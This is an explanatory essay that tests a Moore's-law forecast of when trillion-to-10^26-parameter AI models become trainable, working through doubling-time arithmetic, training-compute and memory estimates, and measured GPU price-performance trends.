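# Using Moore's law to forecast when very large AI models can be trained

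## What Moore's law says and what it means for a model to be trainable

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals, usually given as two years. A transistor is a tiny electronic switch, and a modern processor holds billions of them. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, described the trend in 1965. Engineers, investors and forecasters have since extended it well beyond what Moore plotted, and some have applied it to artificial intelligence. If chips improve at a known rate, and larger AI models need better chips, it seems possible to calculate the year someone could train a model of a given size.

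A 2025 paper from Tsinghua University uses Moore's law to make a simple forecast of when much larger models can be trained. It starts from a model with 10^12 (one trillion) parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and considers models with 10^18, 10^21 and 10^26 parameters. It assumes that chip performance doubles every 18 months and that model size can double with it at little extra cost, which puts the largest model about 70 years away.

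### Components on a chip

Moore's original claim was about the number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each component. A simple chip cost nearly the same to make however many components it carried, so adding components lowered the cost of each one. Beyond a certain number, chips failed so often in manufacture that the cost per component rose again. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, put the cheapest number at 50. That number had been growing by "roughly a factor of two per year", and Moore expected the growth to continue for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 components per chip by 1975. Components included resistors and diodes as well as transistors.

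Moore based his forecast on little evidence. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) recalled that his plotted points ran from a single transistor in 1959 to a device of about sixty components that was still in the laboratory, and that he extended the same line for another decade.

Ten years later the trend had held up well, and Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke the growth down into its causes. Since 1959 the area of the largest chips had grown about 20-fold, and finer lines had packed components about 32 times as densely. Together these explained a 640-fold increase, but annual doubling required about 65,000-fold. Moore credited the remaining factor of 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", mostly the removal of wasted space between components. Removing the little waste that was left could add perhaps another factor of four, so Moore expected growth to slow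 to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

The pace slowed sooner than Moore expected. Mollick (2006) traces the error to a new type of memory chip that Moore knew about from working at Intel and expected to keep the old pace going. The chip failed because stray radiation corrupted its stored data. Tuomi points out in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that the newest chip in the 1975 figures stored 16,384 bits, but the arithmetic only works for a chip with about 64,000 components. Tuomi also notes that in 1965 Moore was counting components on the cheapest chip to make, but in 1975 he was counting them on the most complex chip anyone could make.

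### Where the 18 months came from

Neither of Moore's statements contains the figure of 18 months. "I never said 18 months," Moore told *Scientific American* in the 1997 interview that Gibbs published as *Gordon E. Moore*. *Moore's Law to rule for another decade* (Kanellos, 2003) attributes the figure to David House, an Intel executive who reckoned that the changes in transistor counts would make computer performance double every 18 months. Moore also told Engineer Live (2005) that the figure "probably" came from House.

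Microprocessor Report (2004) instead attributes the 18-month figure to people splitting the difference between Moore's 12 months and his 24. That may well be how the figure spread, but the report names nobody, whereas Moore named a colleague, House, and said House was describing the performance of computers. People only later applied the figure to the number of transistors.

The choice of doubling time matters a great deal over long periods. Microprocessor Report started from 50 transistors on a chip in 1965 and projected the count to 2004. Doubling every 12 months gives 27.4 trillion transistors, every 18 months gives 3.3 billion, and every 24 months gives 37 million. The six-month difference between the last two doubling times changes the result by a factor of about 90 over the 39 years. Intel's actual processors in 2004 had between 125 million and 592 million transistors. The magazine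 judged the 24-month version the most accurate, which is fair for ordinary chips, although the largest chip on its list is proportionally closer to the 18-month projection.

### Why smaller transistors were also faster

House could expect performance to grow more quickly than transistor counts because shrinking a transistor also made it faster. Moore had noted this in 1965, and Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues worked out the rules that engineers now call Dennard scaling in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974).

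If a manufacturer shrinks every dimension of a transistor by a factor k and lowers its voltage by the same factor, the transistor covers 1/k² of the area and can switch k times as fast. Its power consumption is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt), times the square of the voltage, times the switching frequency. These are multiplied by 1/k, 1/k² and k, so power per transistor falls to 1/k² of what it was. Area falls by the same factor, so each square millimeter of chip gives off as much heat as before. With k = 1.4, a new generation has about twice as many transistors in the same space, running 40 percent faster and no hotter. *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (Shape of Code, 2026) points out that without a rule like this, a chip with ever more transistors would eventually melt.

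Real chips never followed the rules exactly. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) notes that supply voltages stayed at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s, and that power densities rose even when voltages fell. By about 2005 the rules had largely stopped holding. Below a certain voltage, which does not fall as transistors shrink, a transistor no longer switches off cleanly and current leaks through it. The insulating layers had also become too thin. Moore said that one crucial layer in the chips Intel was then bringing into production was only a couple of molecules thick, and electrons passed straight through it. He told Engineer Live that Intel's chief technology officer had extrapolated the trend in energy density and found that chips would surpass the surface of the sun.

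Constantin writes in *The Transistor Cliff* that clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, has been flat since 2004. Transistors kept shrinking, but designers used the extra ones to add processing units that work side by side. These units help little when a program must do one thing after another. Flat clock speeds hold back AI training much less, because training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and many units can share that work. Training usually runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with thousands of small units. AI hardware therefore kept improving quickly after 2005, but not for the reason House gave, so anyone who applies the 18-month figure to today's chips needs fresh measurements to support it.

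### Three quantities with one name

According to Tuomi, people in the 1980s took Moore's law to mean that transistor counts double every 18 months. By the early 1990s they applied the same doubling time to the power of a microprocessor, and later in that decade to the computing power available at a fixed cost. Moore observed that people had come to connect the name with nearly any exponential change in technology.

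For forecasting AI these quantities need separate names:

- Transistor count is the number of transistors on a chip, which is the nearest of the three to what Moore wrote about.
- Chip performance is how much arithmetic a chip does per second. The unit is FLOP/s, where one FLOP (floating-point operation) is a single addition or multiplication.
- Price-performance is the FLOP/s that one dollar of hardware buys.

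Transistor counts and performance often rise together, but they don't have to. Mollick gives the example of Intel's 486 processor, which ran 20 million instructions per second in its 1989 version and 41 million in its 1991 version, with the same number of transistors. Constantin also reports that the cost of a transistor stopped falling in 2011, even as the number on each chip kept rising. Yet popular wordings of the law still include low cost. Intel's *Moore's Law* (2023) describes a doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost", and the Tsinghua forecast similarly assumes that models can double in size at little extra expense.

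### Parameters and training compute

A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI models, passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each connection between two units has a weight, which sets how strongly one affects the other. The weights make up nearly all of the parameters. A network has far more parameters than units, because connecting 1,000 units to another 1,000 takes a million weights, but Constantin treats the two counts as equivalent. Below, model size always means the number of parameters.

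Training consists of showing the network examples and nudging the parameters so that its predictions improve. For a language model the examples are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Processing one token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more. So there is a convenient rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × number of training tokens

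Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run, whereas FLOP/s is a measure of speed. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion parameters and trained on at least 300 billion tokens. At about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that comes to about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

The machine has to supply that total. Constantin calculates the available compute by multiplying the training time, the number of processors, the peak speed of each, and the utilization rate, which is the share of time the processors spend doing useful arithmetic. Utilization ranges from about 30 to 75 percent, because processors wait for data from memory and from one another. Adding more processors tends to lower it.

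The phrase "parameters used per token" is needed because some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. GPT-3 uses all 175 billion. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and runs only a few of them for each token. Such a model might have a trillion total parameters and 50 billion active ones. It needs the memory of a trillion-parameter model, but each token takes as much arithmetic as in a 50-billion-parameter model. Knowing only that a model has a trillion parameters therefore leaves its training compute uncertain by a factor of 20 or more.

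### Three senses of "trainable"

In the weakest sense, a model is trainable if it fits in the machine's memory, which depends on its total parameters. A common training set-up needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to hold the parameter itself, the latest correction to it and running averages of past corrections. In a stricter sense, training must also finish in an acceptable time, which depends on active parameters, the amount of data and the speed of the machine. Constantin puts the longest runs at about six months and doubts that firms would find it profitable to spend years on one model. Finally, someone must be able to pay for the training, which depends on price-performance and the buyer's budget.

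Suppose a trillion-parameter model, with every parameter active, is trained on 100 chips. Each chip has 192 gigabytes of memory and a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, runs at 40 percent utilization, and rents for $2 an hour. These are round numbers for illustration. The model needs 16 terabytes of memory and the chips have 19.2 in total, so it fits, with some room for intermediate results.

Training the model on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The machine supplies 4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, so the run would take 1.5 billion seconds, or about 48 years, and the rent would cost roughly $83 million. A laboratory with $10 million could load the model into memory but couldn't afford to train it.

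Using more chips would shorten the training run without lowering its cost. About 17,400 chips could finish in 100 days, but they would use the same number of chip-hours, so the rent would still be $83 million (somewhat more in practice, because utilization would fall). If the model were instead a mixture of experts with 50 billion active parameters, the compute would drop to a twentieth, while the memory requirement would stay the same. The original 100 chips would then need about two years and four months, at a cost of about $4 million. That is within the laboratory's budget, but still too slow unless it rents more chips for a shorter time.

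Memory is the easiest of the three limits to calculate for the model sizes in the Tsinghua forecast, because it depends only on total parameters. The figures below are again based on 16 bytes per parameter and 192-gigabyte chips.

| Total parameters | Memory for training | Chips needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 16 terabytes | 84 |
| 10^18 | 16 million terabytes | 83 million |
| 10^21 | 16 billion terabytes | 83 billion |
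| 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^15 terabytes | 8.3 × 10^15 |

The last row comes to about a million chips for every person alive, before the model has processed a single token.

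## How a doubling time is turned into a date

Unlike those chip counts, which assume that chips stay as they are, a forecast from Moore's law assumes that chips keep improving until the budget needed to train a trillion-parameter model today is enough to train one with 10^26 parameters. Calculating when that will happen requires three numbers: the size of the largest model anyone can train now, the size of the target model, and the doubling time.

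### Counting the doublings

Suppose the largest trainable model has N0 parameters today, and that this maximum doubles every T years. After one doubling time it is 2 × N0, after two it is 4 × N0, and after three it is 8 × N0. In t years there is room for t/T doublings, so:

maximum trainable size = N0 × 2^(t/T)

To find out when the maximum reaches some target size N, put N on the left and divide both sides by N0:

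N / N0 = 2^(t/T)

The left side is the growth still needed, as a multiple of today's size. The remaining problem is to find how many doublings produce that much growth, and this is what a base-2 logarithm (log2) counts. The log2 of 8 is 3, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and the log2 of 1,024 is 10. So t/T equals log2(N / N0). Multiplying by T turns the count of doublings into years, and adding the years to the starting date gives the forecast:

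date = start + T × log2(N / N0)

The number of doublings is easy to estimate for powers of ten. Ten doublings multiply a number by 1,024, or about 1,000, so each factor of 1,000 takes about ten doublings and each factor of ten takes about 3.32.

The number of doublings need not be a whole number. In half a doubling time, a quantity grows by a factor of the square root of 2, or about 41 percent, because growing by that factor twice in a row doubles it.

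### The Tsinghua forecast worked through

The Tsinghua paper sets T at 18 months and N0 at 10^12. Its three targets are estimates of the model size at which AI could reliably find correct answers by trial and error, made by extending a trend line fitted to far smaller models. The estimates are about 10^18 parameters for mathematics, law and coding, where the rules are clear; about 10^21 for answering factual questions and for writing patents or medical and academic papers; and about 10^26 for general language, meaning anything on the internet.

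The smallest target requires million-fold growth, from 10^12 to 10^18. Each factor of ten takes about 3.32 doublings, so six factors of ten take 19.9. At a year and a half each, those doublings take 29.9 years. The table shows the results of the same calculation for the other targets, with dates counted from February 2025, the month whose prices the paper uses elsewhere.

| Target size | Growth needed | Doublings | Years | Date | Authors' figure |
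|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 10^6 | 19.9 | 29.9 | about 2055 | about 30 years |
| 10^21 | 10^9 | 29.9 | 44.8 | about 2070 | about 40 years |
| 10^26 | 10^14 | 46.5 | 69.8 | about 2095 | 70 years |

The apparent error in the middle row probably comes from rounding to the nearest ten years, which turns 29.9, 44.8 and 69.8 into 30, 40 and 70. Forty-five years is the better figure, because doubling every 18 months for 40 years would only reach 10^20.

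Doubling every 18 months is roughly a hundredfold increase per decade, which gives a quick check on all three rows. Seven decades therefore multiply the starting figure by about 10^14, enough to go from 10^12 to 10^26.

With steady doubling, the largest trainable model would have 10^19 parameters halfway through the 70 years, one ten-millionth of the 10^26 target. Half of the 10^26 parameters would be added in the last 18 months. Whether each doubling comes on time is therefore a better test of the forecast than how close models are to the target, and people can start checking the doublings within a few years.

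The paper is less clear about what "trainable" means. It gives dates by which developers could train the models, but the only hardware requirement it calculates is for storing the largest one, which would take about 5 × 10^15 of the chips on sale in 2025. That figure excludes what training would require. The formula works equally well for memory, training time or money, provided that T is the doubling time of whichever one limits model size. These doubling times may differ, but the paper uses a single figure, for chip performance, without specifying which of the three is the limit.

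### What the dates depend on

The arithmetic is sound, so any serious error has to come from what goes into it. The forecast needs six premises:

1. Chip performance doubles every 18 months.
2. Trainable model size doubles whenever chip performance doubles.
3. The cost of training the largest model stays roughly constant while its size grows.
4. The largest model anyone could train at the start had 10^12 parameters.
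5. The trend continues for another 20 to 47 doublings, depending on the target.
6. The number of parameters needed for each kind of task does not change.

The first three premises together determine T, the doubling time of model size. The 18 months is the doubling time of chip performance, and it can serve as T only if model size keeps pace with performance and developers don't change how much they spend. If model size doubled only once for every two doublings in performance, T would be three years and the largest model would be 140 years away. If developers spent more on each new model, T would be shorter than 18 months and all three dates would come sooner.

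These errors can also cancel out. Suppose chips improved more slowly than assumed while budgets grew. Model size might still double every 18 months, and the forecast would look right for years even though two of its premises were wrong. It could then fail suddenly if budgets stopped growing.

Premises 4 and 6 set the starting size, N0, and the target size, N, in the formula. Only their ratio matters, so a target ten times too high has the same effect on the date as a starting size ten times too low.

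The formula is useless without premise 5, although the premise contributes no number to it. There is some reason to doubt that a single doubling time can describe 70 years. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, cite studies in which computers improved faster than exponentially over long periods. They suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less. The two nearer targets fall within that span, but the 10^26 target lies about 20 years beyond it. Faster-than-exponential growth would bring that date forward, while a slowdown would delay it or prevent the target from ever being reached.

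The Tsinghua paper makes its dates conditional on Moore's law continuing. It also says that a larger model needs more training data and suitable training techniques, and that even with better hardware, researchers would need a breakthrough in training large models stably on limited data. However, its abstract gives the 70-year figure without mentioning data or technique.

The need for more data conflicts with premise 2, because training compute grows with both parameters and tokens. If a developer doubles the parameters and keeps the same training data, the compute doubles, and a chip that is twice as fast can do the work in the same time. If the data also has to double, the compute quadruples, and the faster chip is no longer enough. The paper mentions the need for more data but leaves it out of the calculation, so its dates are best read as the earliest that hardware would allow at constant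 cost, assuming data and technique keep up.

### Which errors matter most

The formula multiplies T by the number of doublings, so it multiplies any error in T by the same number. Adding one month to the doubling time delays the 10^18 model by 19.9 months and the 10^26 model by 46.5 months, or nearly four years. The next table shows the wait for each target with doubling times of 12 months (Moore, 1965), 18 months (usually credited to House) and 24 months (Moore, 1975).

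| Target size | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months | Effect of one extra month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 19.9 years | 29.9 years | 39.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 10^21 | 29.9 years | 44.8 years | 59.8 years | 2.5 years |
| 10^26 | 46.5 years | 69.8 years | 93.0 years | 3.9 years |

All three doubling times have gone by the name of Moore's law, and for the largest model they give dates 46 years apart.

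An error in the starting size matters much less, because it changes the number of doublings by the same amount for every target. If developers could already train a model of 10^13 parameters in early 2025, reaching any target would take 3.32 fewer doublings, and each date would come five years sooner.

10^12 was probably too low. *M6-10T* (2021) had already described a method for training models with several trillion parameters, in which the network's layers at first share one set of parameters. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters in total, and Alibaba (2026) gives 2.4 trillion for its Qwen3.8-Max. Developers chose these sizes and may have been able to train even larger models.

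Correcting the starting point hardly changes the forecast. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, while the formula gives a maximum of 1.9 trillion for that month. Restarting the formula from Kimi K3 moves the date for 10^26 parameters from late 2094 to early 2094.

The forecast date is much more sensitive to the doubling time, T, than to the starting size, N0. Changing T from 18 months to 24 delays the largest model by 23 years. For an error in N0 to cause the same delay, the true starting size would have to be about 46,000 times smaller than assumed, or some 22 million parameters. An error that large in the size of current models is implausible, but estimates of the doubling time often differ by six months.

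Even careless rounding can have a visible effect. Published growth rates are often percentages per year, and a forecaster has to convert them:

T in years = 1 / log2(yearly growth factor)

Doubling every two years means growing by 41.4 percent a year, which Farmer and Lafond reasonably round to "about 40%". Converting 40 percent back into a doubling time gives 24.7 months instead of 24, which adds almost three years to the wait for 10^26. A popular shortcut, dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate, works for slow growth such as interest on savings but causes a much larger error here. An 18-month doubling time corresponds to growth of 59 percent a year, but the shortcut converts that rate to a doubling time of about 14 months, which would cut the 70-year forecast to 55 years.

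The forecast date also depends on the choice of data, even between chips sold by the same company in the same year. The doubling time between two observations is the time between them divided by the number of doublings. From the 50 components of 1965 to the 125 million transistors on the smallest of Intel's 2004 processors mentioned earlier, there were 21.3 doublings in 39 years, or one every 22 months. Using the largest, with 592 million transistors, gives one every 20 months. Reaching 10^26 parameters would take about 85 years at the first rate and 77 at the second.

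### Putting error bars on the date

The Tsinghua paper gives single dates with no margin of error. Farmer and Lafond warn that such forecasts can be "dangerous if they are taken too seriously", and their work offers a way to estimate a margin. They collected cost records for 53 improving technologies, including transistors, solar panels and Japanese beer. For each technology, they picked a past year, estimated the trend from the five yearly changes leading up to it, and compared the resulting forecast with what happened. Repeating this for every possible year gave them 6,391 forecasts reaching up to 20 years ahead.

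They treated each technology as following a steady trend with a random shock every year. A shock is permanent: after an unusually good year, costs carry on falling from the new, lower level and do not drift back to the old line. On this model the expected squared error of a forecast (measured on a logarithmic scale, and leaving out a correction that matters only for short records) is:

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

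Here K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term in the brackets comes from future shocks. The second comes from error in the estimated trend, and it becomes the larger term when τ is greater than m, meaning that the forecast covers more years than the data behind it. Farmer and Lafond found that the model fitted the actual errors well after they allowed each year's shocks to carry over partly into the next.

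The record of transistor prices covers 38 years, with a typical yearly shock of about 24 percent. From this record, a forecaster could estimate an 18-month doubling time to within roughly a month and a half. Over 46.5 doublings, that error adds up to six years. Future shocks widen the margin to about seven and a half years, so there would be roughly a two-in-three chance that the 10^26 model becomes trainable between 62 and 77 years after the start. For the 10^18 model, the margin is about four years.

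This margin is only a rough guide. It applies data on transistor prices to model sizes, and over 70 years, far beyond the 20 that Farmer and Lafond tested. Allowing for the carry-over between years would widen it somewhat. The margin also covers only random variation around a chosen trend, and changing the doubling time from 18 months to 24 moves the date by three times the margin.

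## Which doubling time to use

Forecasters can base the doubling time on data instead of assuming 18 months, because several groups have measured the trends in chip makers' published specifications. Their measurements give more than one doubling time because arithmetic speed, price, power consumption and memory improve at different rates. Each of these limits training in a different way.

For *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues collected the specifications of 102 GPUs that Nvidia released for data centers between 2007 and 2025. Nvidia sells over 90 percent of data center GPUs. Speed in 16-bit arithmetic, where each number takes up 16 binary digits (bits), doubled every 1.43 years, and speed in 32-bit arithmetic doubled every 1.67 years. Memory size doubled only every 3.29 years, and memory bandwidth, the amount of data a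 chip can move to or from memory each second, doubled every 3.41 years. Release prices doubled every 5.03 years, and power consumption doubled about every 15 years.

For a buyer on a fixed budget, the relevant trend is speed per dollar, which grows more slowly than speed because newer chips cost more. On average, 16-bit speed doubled 0.70 times a year and price doubled 0.20 times, so speed per dollar doubled 0.50 times a year, or once every two years. Del Sozzo and colleagues also fitted a trend directly to speed per dollar, using the 68 chips whose prices they could find, and found that it grew 41 percent a year, which is nearly the same rate. Subtracting the doublings in power instead of price gives the growth in speed per watt.

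| Quantity | Doubling time | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Speed (16-bit) | 1.43 years | How long training takes on a given number of chips |
| Speed per watt | about 1.6 years | How much training a given power supply can support |
| Speed per dollar | about 2 years | What training costs |
| Memory size | 3.29 years | Whether the model fits on a given number of chips |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.41 years | How much of its peak speed a chip can use |

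The 18-month doubling time in the Tsinghua forecast is close to the measured figure for chip speed. But the forecast also holds cost constant, so the right measure is speed per dollar. At two years per doubling, the model with 10^26 parameters is 93 years away instead of 70.

If memory is the limit, the wait is much longer. On a fixed number of chips, with memory doubling every 3.29 years, the largest model would be 153 years away. On a fixed budget, it would be about 370 years away, because Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory per dollar grew by only about 9 percent a year, or one doubling in eight years. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the price of a GPU covers arithmetic units as well as memory. A developer short only of memory could keep part of the model in cheaper memory outside the GPU, although training would then run more slowly.

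Bandwidth matters because a chip can't calculate with data it hasn't received. The 2007 chip at the start of the record could do about 4.5 calculations in the time it took to move one byte of data. The most powerful recent chips can do about 300, so they sit idle unless a program uses each byte hundreds of times. Engineers call this the memory wall. The problem is fairly manageable in training, because a chip can fetch a parameter once and apply it to many tokens, but the gap between calculation speed and bandwidth widens with every generation.

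### What a dollar buys

In 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, instead estimated how much computing power buyers got per dollar. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, it divided the total computing power of the AI chips sold by the amount spent on them, so widely sold chips count for more than rare ones. The data covered 24 chip models from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and others. Adjusted for inflation, performance per dollar grew by 49 percent a year, a doubling time of 1.7 years (90 percent confidence interval: 1.4 to 2.3 years). Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives the same figure.

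In 2022 Epoch AI had reported much slower progress. Its researchers studied 470 GPUs that Nvidia, AMD and Intel released between 2006 and 2021, and found that 32-bit speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95 percent interval 2.24 to 2.72). They considered a doubling time below two years or above three implausible. The earlier GPU estimates they reviewed ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) gave 2.5 years for GPUs in general and 2.1 years (interval 1.6 to 2.9) for chips commonly used in notable AI experiments.

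The confidence intervals from 2022 and 2026 barely overlap, mostly because the estimates use different chips and different measures. Each interval covers only the uncertainty in fitting a trend to one set of chips, measured in one way.

### Why the estimates differ

The doubling time depends on which chips are counted. Epoch's 2022 figure of 2.46 years covers GPUs of every kind, including gaming cards. The 26 chips in the same dataset that researchers commonly used for machine learning improved faster, doubling every 2.07 years. Epoch suspected that part of the difference came from laboratories spending more and moving to better chips, which would exaggerate how fast the hardware was improving. The chips with the best value in each month improved more slowly, doubling every 2.95 years.

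Weighting by sales gives a chip that hardly anyone bought less influence on the trend than one that filled data centers. But it makes the trend depend on what people choose to buy. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, yet buyers spent about 20 times as much on the GB300.

Nvidia usually announces no official price for its top chips, and large customers negotiate what they pay. Del Sozzo and colleagues therefore had to leave a third of their chips out of the per-dollar calculations. The prices they did find follow a trend only loosely, with release date accounting for 54 percent of the variation in price (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 91 percent of the variation in 16-bit speed.

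Epoch priced the H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023, at $30,000 in that year and $26,000 in 2025, based on reports of what buyers paid. Google and Amazon design chips for their own use, so Epoch priced those chips at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners. This partly explains why Google's TPU v6e looks so cheap, since an outside customer would also pay Google's profit margin.

Without adjusting for inflation, Epoch's estimate of growth in computing performance per dollar falls from 49 percent a year to 45 percent. The doubling time lengthens by about a month and a half, which adds six years to the wait for 10^26 parameters. Del Sozzo and colleagues used unadjusted prices, so their two-year doubling time would be slightly shorter in constant dollars. The adjustment is imperfect. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* uses consumer prices because nobody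 publishes a comprehensive price index for AI goods, so it measures computing power against what else the money could have bought.

**Peak or achieved speed.** All of these studies use the maximum speed on the specification sheet, but chips reach only part of it in training. If that share (the utilization rate) stays the same, it doesn't affect the doubling time. At 1.43 years per doubling, maximum speed doubles seven times in a decade. If utilization fell from 60 percent to 30 percent over that decade, achieved speed would double only six times, or once every 1.67 years. The memory wall makes some decline plausible.

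The largest disagreement is over whether to count the jump in speed from tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers in a single step. Nvidia introduced them in 2017 with the V100, which could do 31 trillion 16-bit operations a second with its ordinary circuits and about 120 trillion with its tensor cores. Epoch AI excludes this jump by fitting separate trends to the two kinds of circuit, and finds that 16-bit speed rises by 36 percent a year, doubling every 2.3 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues fit one trend to whichever circuit is faster and get 62 percent a year.

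The study argues that the two kinds of circuit should not be treated separately, because they compete for space on the same chip. That is a good argument if the aim is to describe the past, but the study's trend also includes a second jump. Nvidia's data-center chips had no 16-bit circuits before 2016, so the study uses 32-bit speeds for earlier chips. Together, the switch to 16 bits and the arrival of tensor cores made chips roughly ten times faster. Without that factor of ten, the doubling time from 2007 to 2025 would have been about 1.9 years. Anyone who projects a doubling time of 1.43 years as far as 10^26 parameters is in effect predicting nearly four more tenfold jumps.

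Estimates of the doubling time for energy efficiency vary for similar reasons. The 2023 Epoch study gives 3.0 years for 32-bit speed per watt, while Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives two years for the leading chips.

### Huang's law and shorter numbers

A chip can also do more operations per second if each operation is less precise. Training at first used mostly 32-bit numbers, then 16-bit numbers, and later 8-bit numbers for much of the work. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the number of operations a chip can do per second, and the same memory holds twice as many numbers.

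Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, counts these gains as progress. An early version had GPUs improving 25-fold every five years, which is a doubling time of 1.08 years. In 2024 Nvidia presented a thousandfold gain in eight years, or a doubling time of 0.8 years. At that rate, a model with 10^26 parameters could be trained within 37 years.

The thousandfold figure compares 16-bit arithmetic on the P100 of 2016, which did 19 trillion operations a second, with 4-bit arithmetic on the B200 of 2024, which does 20,000 trillion. The B200 figure also assumes sparsity, a shortcut that lets the processor skip half of the numbers when they are zero. With 16-bit numbers and no shortcut, the B200 does about 2,250 trillion operations a second, so the gain is 118-fold and the doubling time is 1.16 years. The B200 consists of two very large chips joined together. Counting only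 one of them reduces the gain to 59-fold and lengthens the doubling time to 1.36 years.

*DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024), by Nvidia's chief scientist, gives a similar breakdown of the 5,000-fold increase between 2012 and 2024 in how fast a single Nvidia chip runs (rather than trains) AI models.

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Shorter numbers, from 32 bits to 4 | 32 |
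| Instructions that do more work at a time | 12.5 |
| Smaller, faster transistors | 3 |
| Skipping zeros | 2 |
| Larger chips | 2 |

The factors multiply to 4,800. The gain from shorter numbers is greater than the eightfold reduction in bits, because a circuit that multiplies two numbers combines each bit of one with each bit of the other, so halving the length of both can shrink the circuit to about a quarter. Sources differ on how much of the gain comes from shorter numbers. For the move from 32 bits to 8, Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law* reports Dally's figure of 16, while The Next Platform attributes only a factor of four to shorter numbers and the rest to chip design.

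By both accounts, smaller transistors and other manufacturing improvements made chips only about 2.5 times faster in a decade, a doubling every seven or eight years. The number of transistors on AI chips has also grown more slowly than Moore's law implies, doubling every 2.9 years according to the 2023 Epoch study. Recent progress has therefore come mainly from using transistors differently.

Del Sozzo and colleagues object to Huang's law because it rests on only five chips and because the number of bits used to represent each number can't keep shrinking. But the gains from using fewer bits have been real so far. *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that one large language model trained about 1.9 times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones.

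There is very little precision left to cut. Nvidia's basic 4-bit format can represent only fifteen values: zero and seven sizes from 0.5 to 6, each positive or negative. To make this workable, the chip divides numbers into blocks of 16 and gives each block its own scale, so the same fifteen values can cover larger or smaller ranges. With a cruder scaling method, a model needed 36 percent more training tokens to do equally well, which offset much of the gain in speed.

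Even with good scaling, training in 4 bits reduces accuracy. In *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026) trained a 430-million-parameter model with various combinations of formats. The best combination that used 4 bits throughout raised prediction error by about 1 percent compared with 16 bits. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) tested models with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens and found that some layers had to stay at higher precision.

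One percent is small, but Kim and colleagues expect the problem to grow with the size of the training run. Some rounding error remains no matter how many parameters or tokens a developer adds. For example, a parameter whose best value lies between two permitted values can keep jumping from one to the other. A larger run reduces the other errors, so rounding accounts for more of the remaining error, and the best precision rises with the compute budget. This is an extrapolation, since their experiments stopped at 0.9 billion parameters, but it suggests using longer numbers for models a million times larger than today's.

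4-bit numbers can be halved only twice, to 2 bits and then to 1 bit, which allows just two possible values. If each halving doubled the speed, shorter numbers could supply two of the 46.5 doublings needed to reach 10^26 parameters.

Using shorter numbers also improves speed more than it reduces memory use. In the method that Kim and colleagues analyze, the chip calculates with rounded parameters but applies its corrections to full-precision copies, which still take up memory.

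Epoch's 2026 analysis tries to adjust for number formats by multiplying each chip's speed by the length of its numbers, so that one 16-bit operation counts as much as four 4-bit ones. This works when halving the length doubles the speed, but on the newest chips it doesn't. Nvidia's B300 is 3.1 times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, so Epoch's method rates it 56 percent higher when using its 4-bit speed. Epoch appears to have used the 4-bit speed for the closely related GB300, which made up more than half of spending by the end of 2025. Using the 8-bit speed would lower growth in performance per dollar from 49 percent a year to about 40 percent and lengthen the doubling time from 1.7 years to about 2.1, close to the two years from Del Sozzo and colleagues.

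### Progress in steps

Performance per dollar moves in steps, because it depends on when new chips go on sale and how quickly buyers switch to them. A doubling time makes this growth look smoother than it is. The steps are easy to see in the figures below, which are spending-weighted averages calculated from Epoch's quarterly data, with an H100 at its 2025 price set to 1.

| Quarter | Performance per dollar | Share of spending on Blackwell chips |
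|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 0.92 | none |
| Mid-2023 | 0.87 | none |
| Mid-2024 | 0.98 | none |
| Late 2024 | 1.29 | 20% |
| Early 2025 | 1.60 | 47% |
| Late 2025 | 2.32 | 79% |

Average performance per dollar barely changed for the first year and a half. It even fell slightly in 2023, because a rush to buy H100s reduced the share of spending that went to better-value chips. Then Nvidia began selling its Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300, and the average roughly doubled within a year. By the last quarter of 2025 most buyers had switched, and growth slowed to 2 or 3 percent for the quarter.

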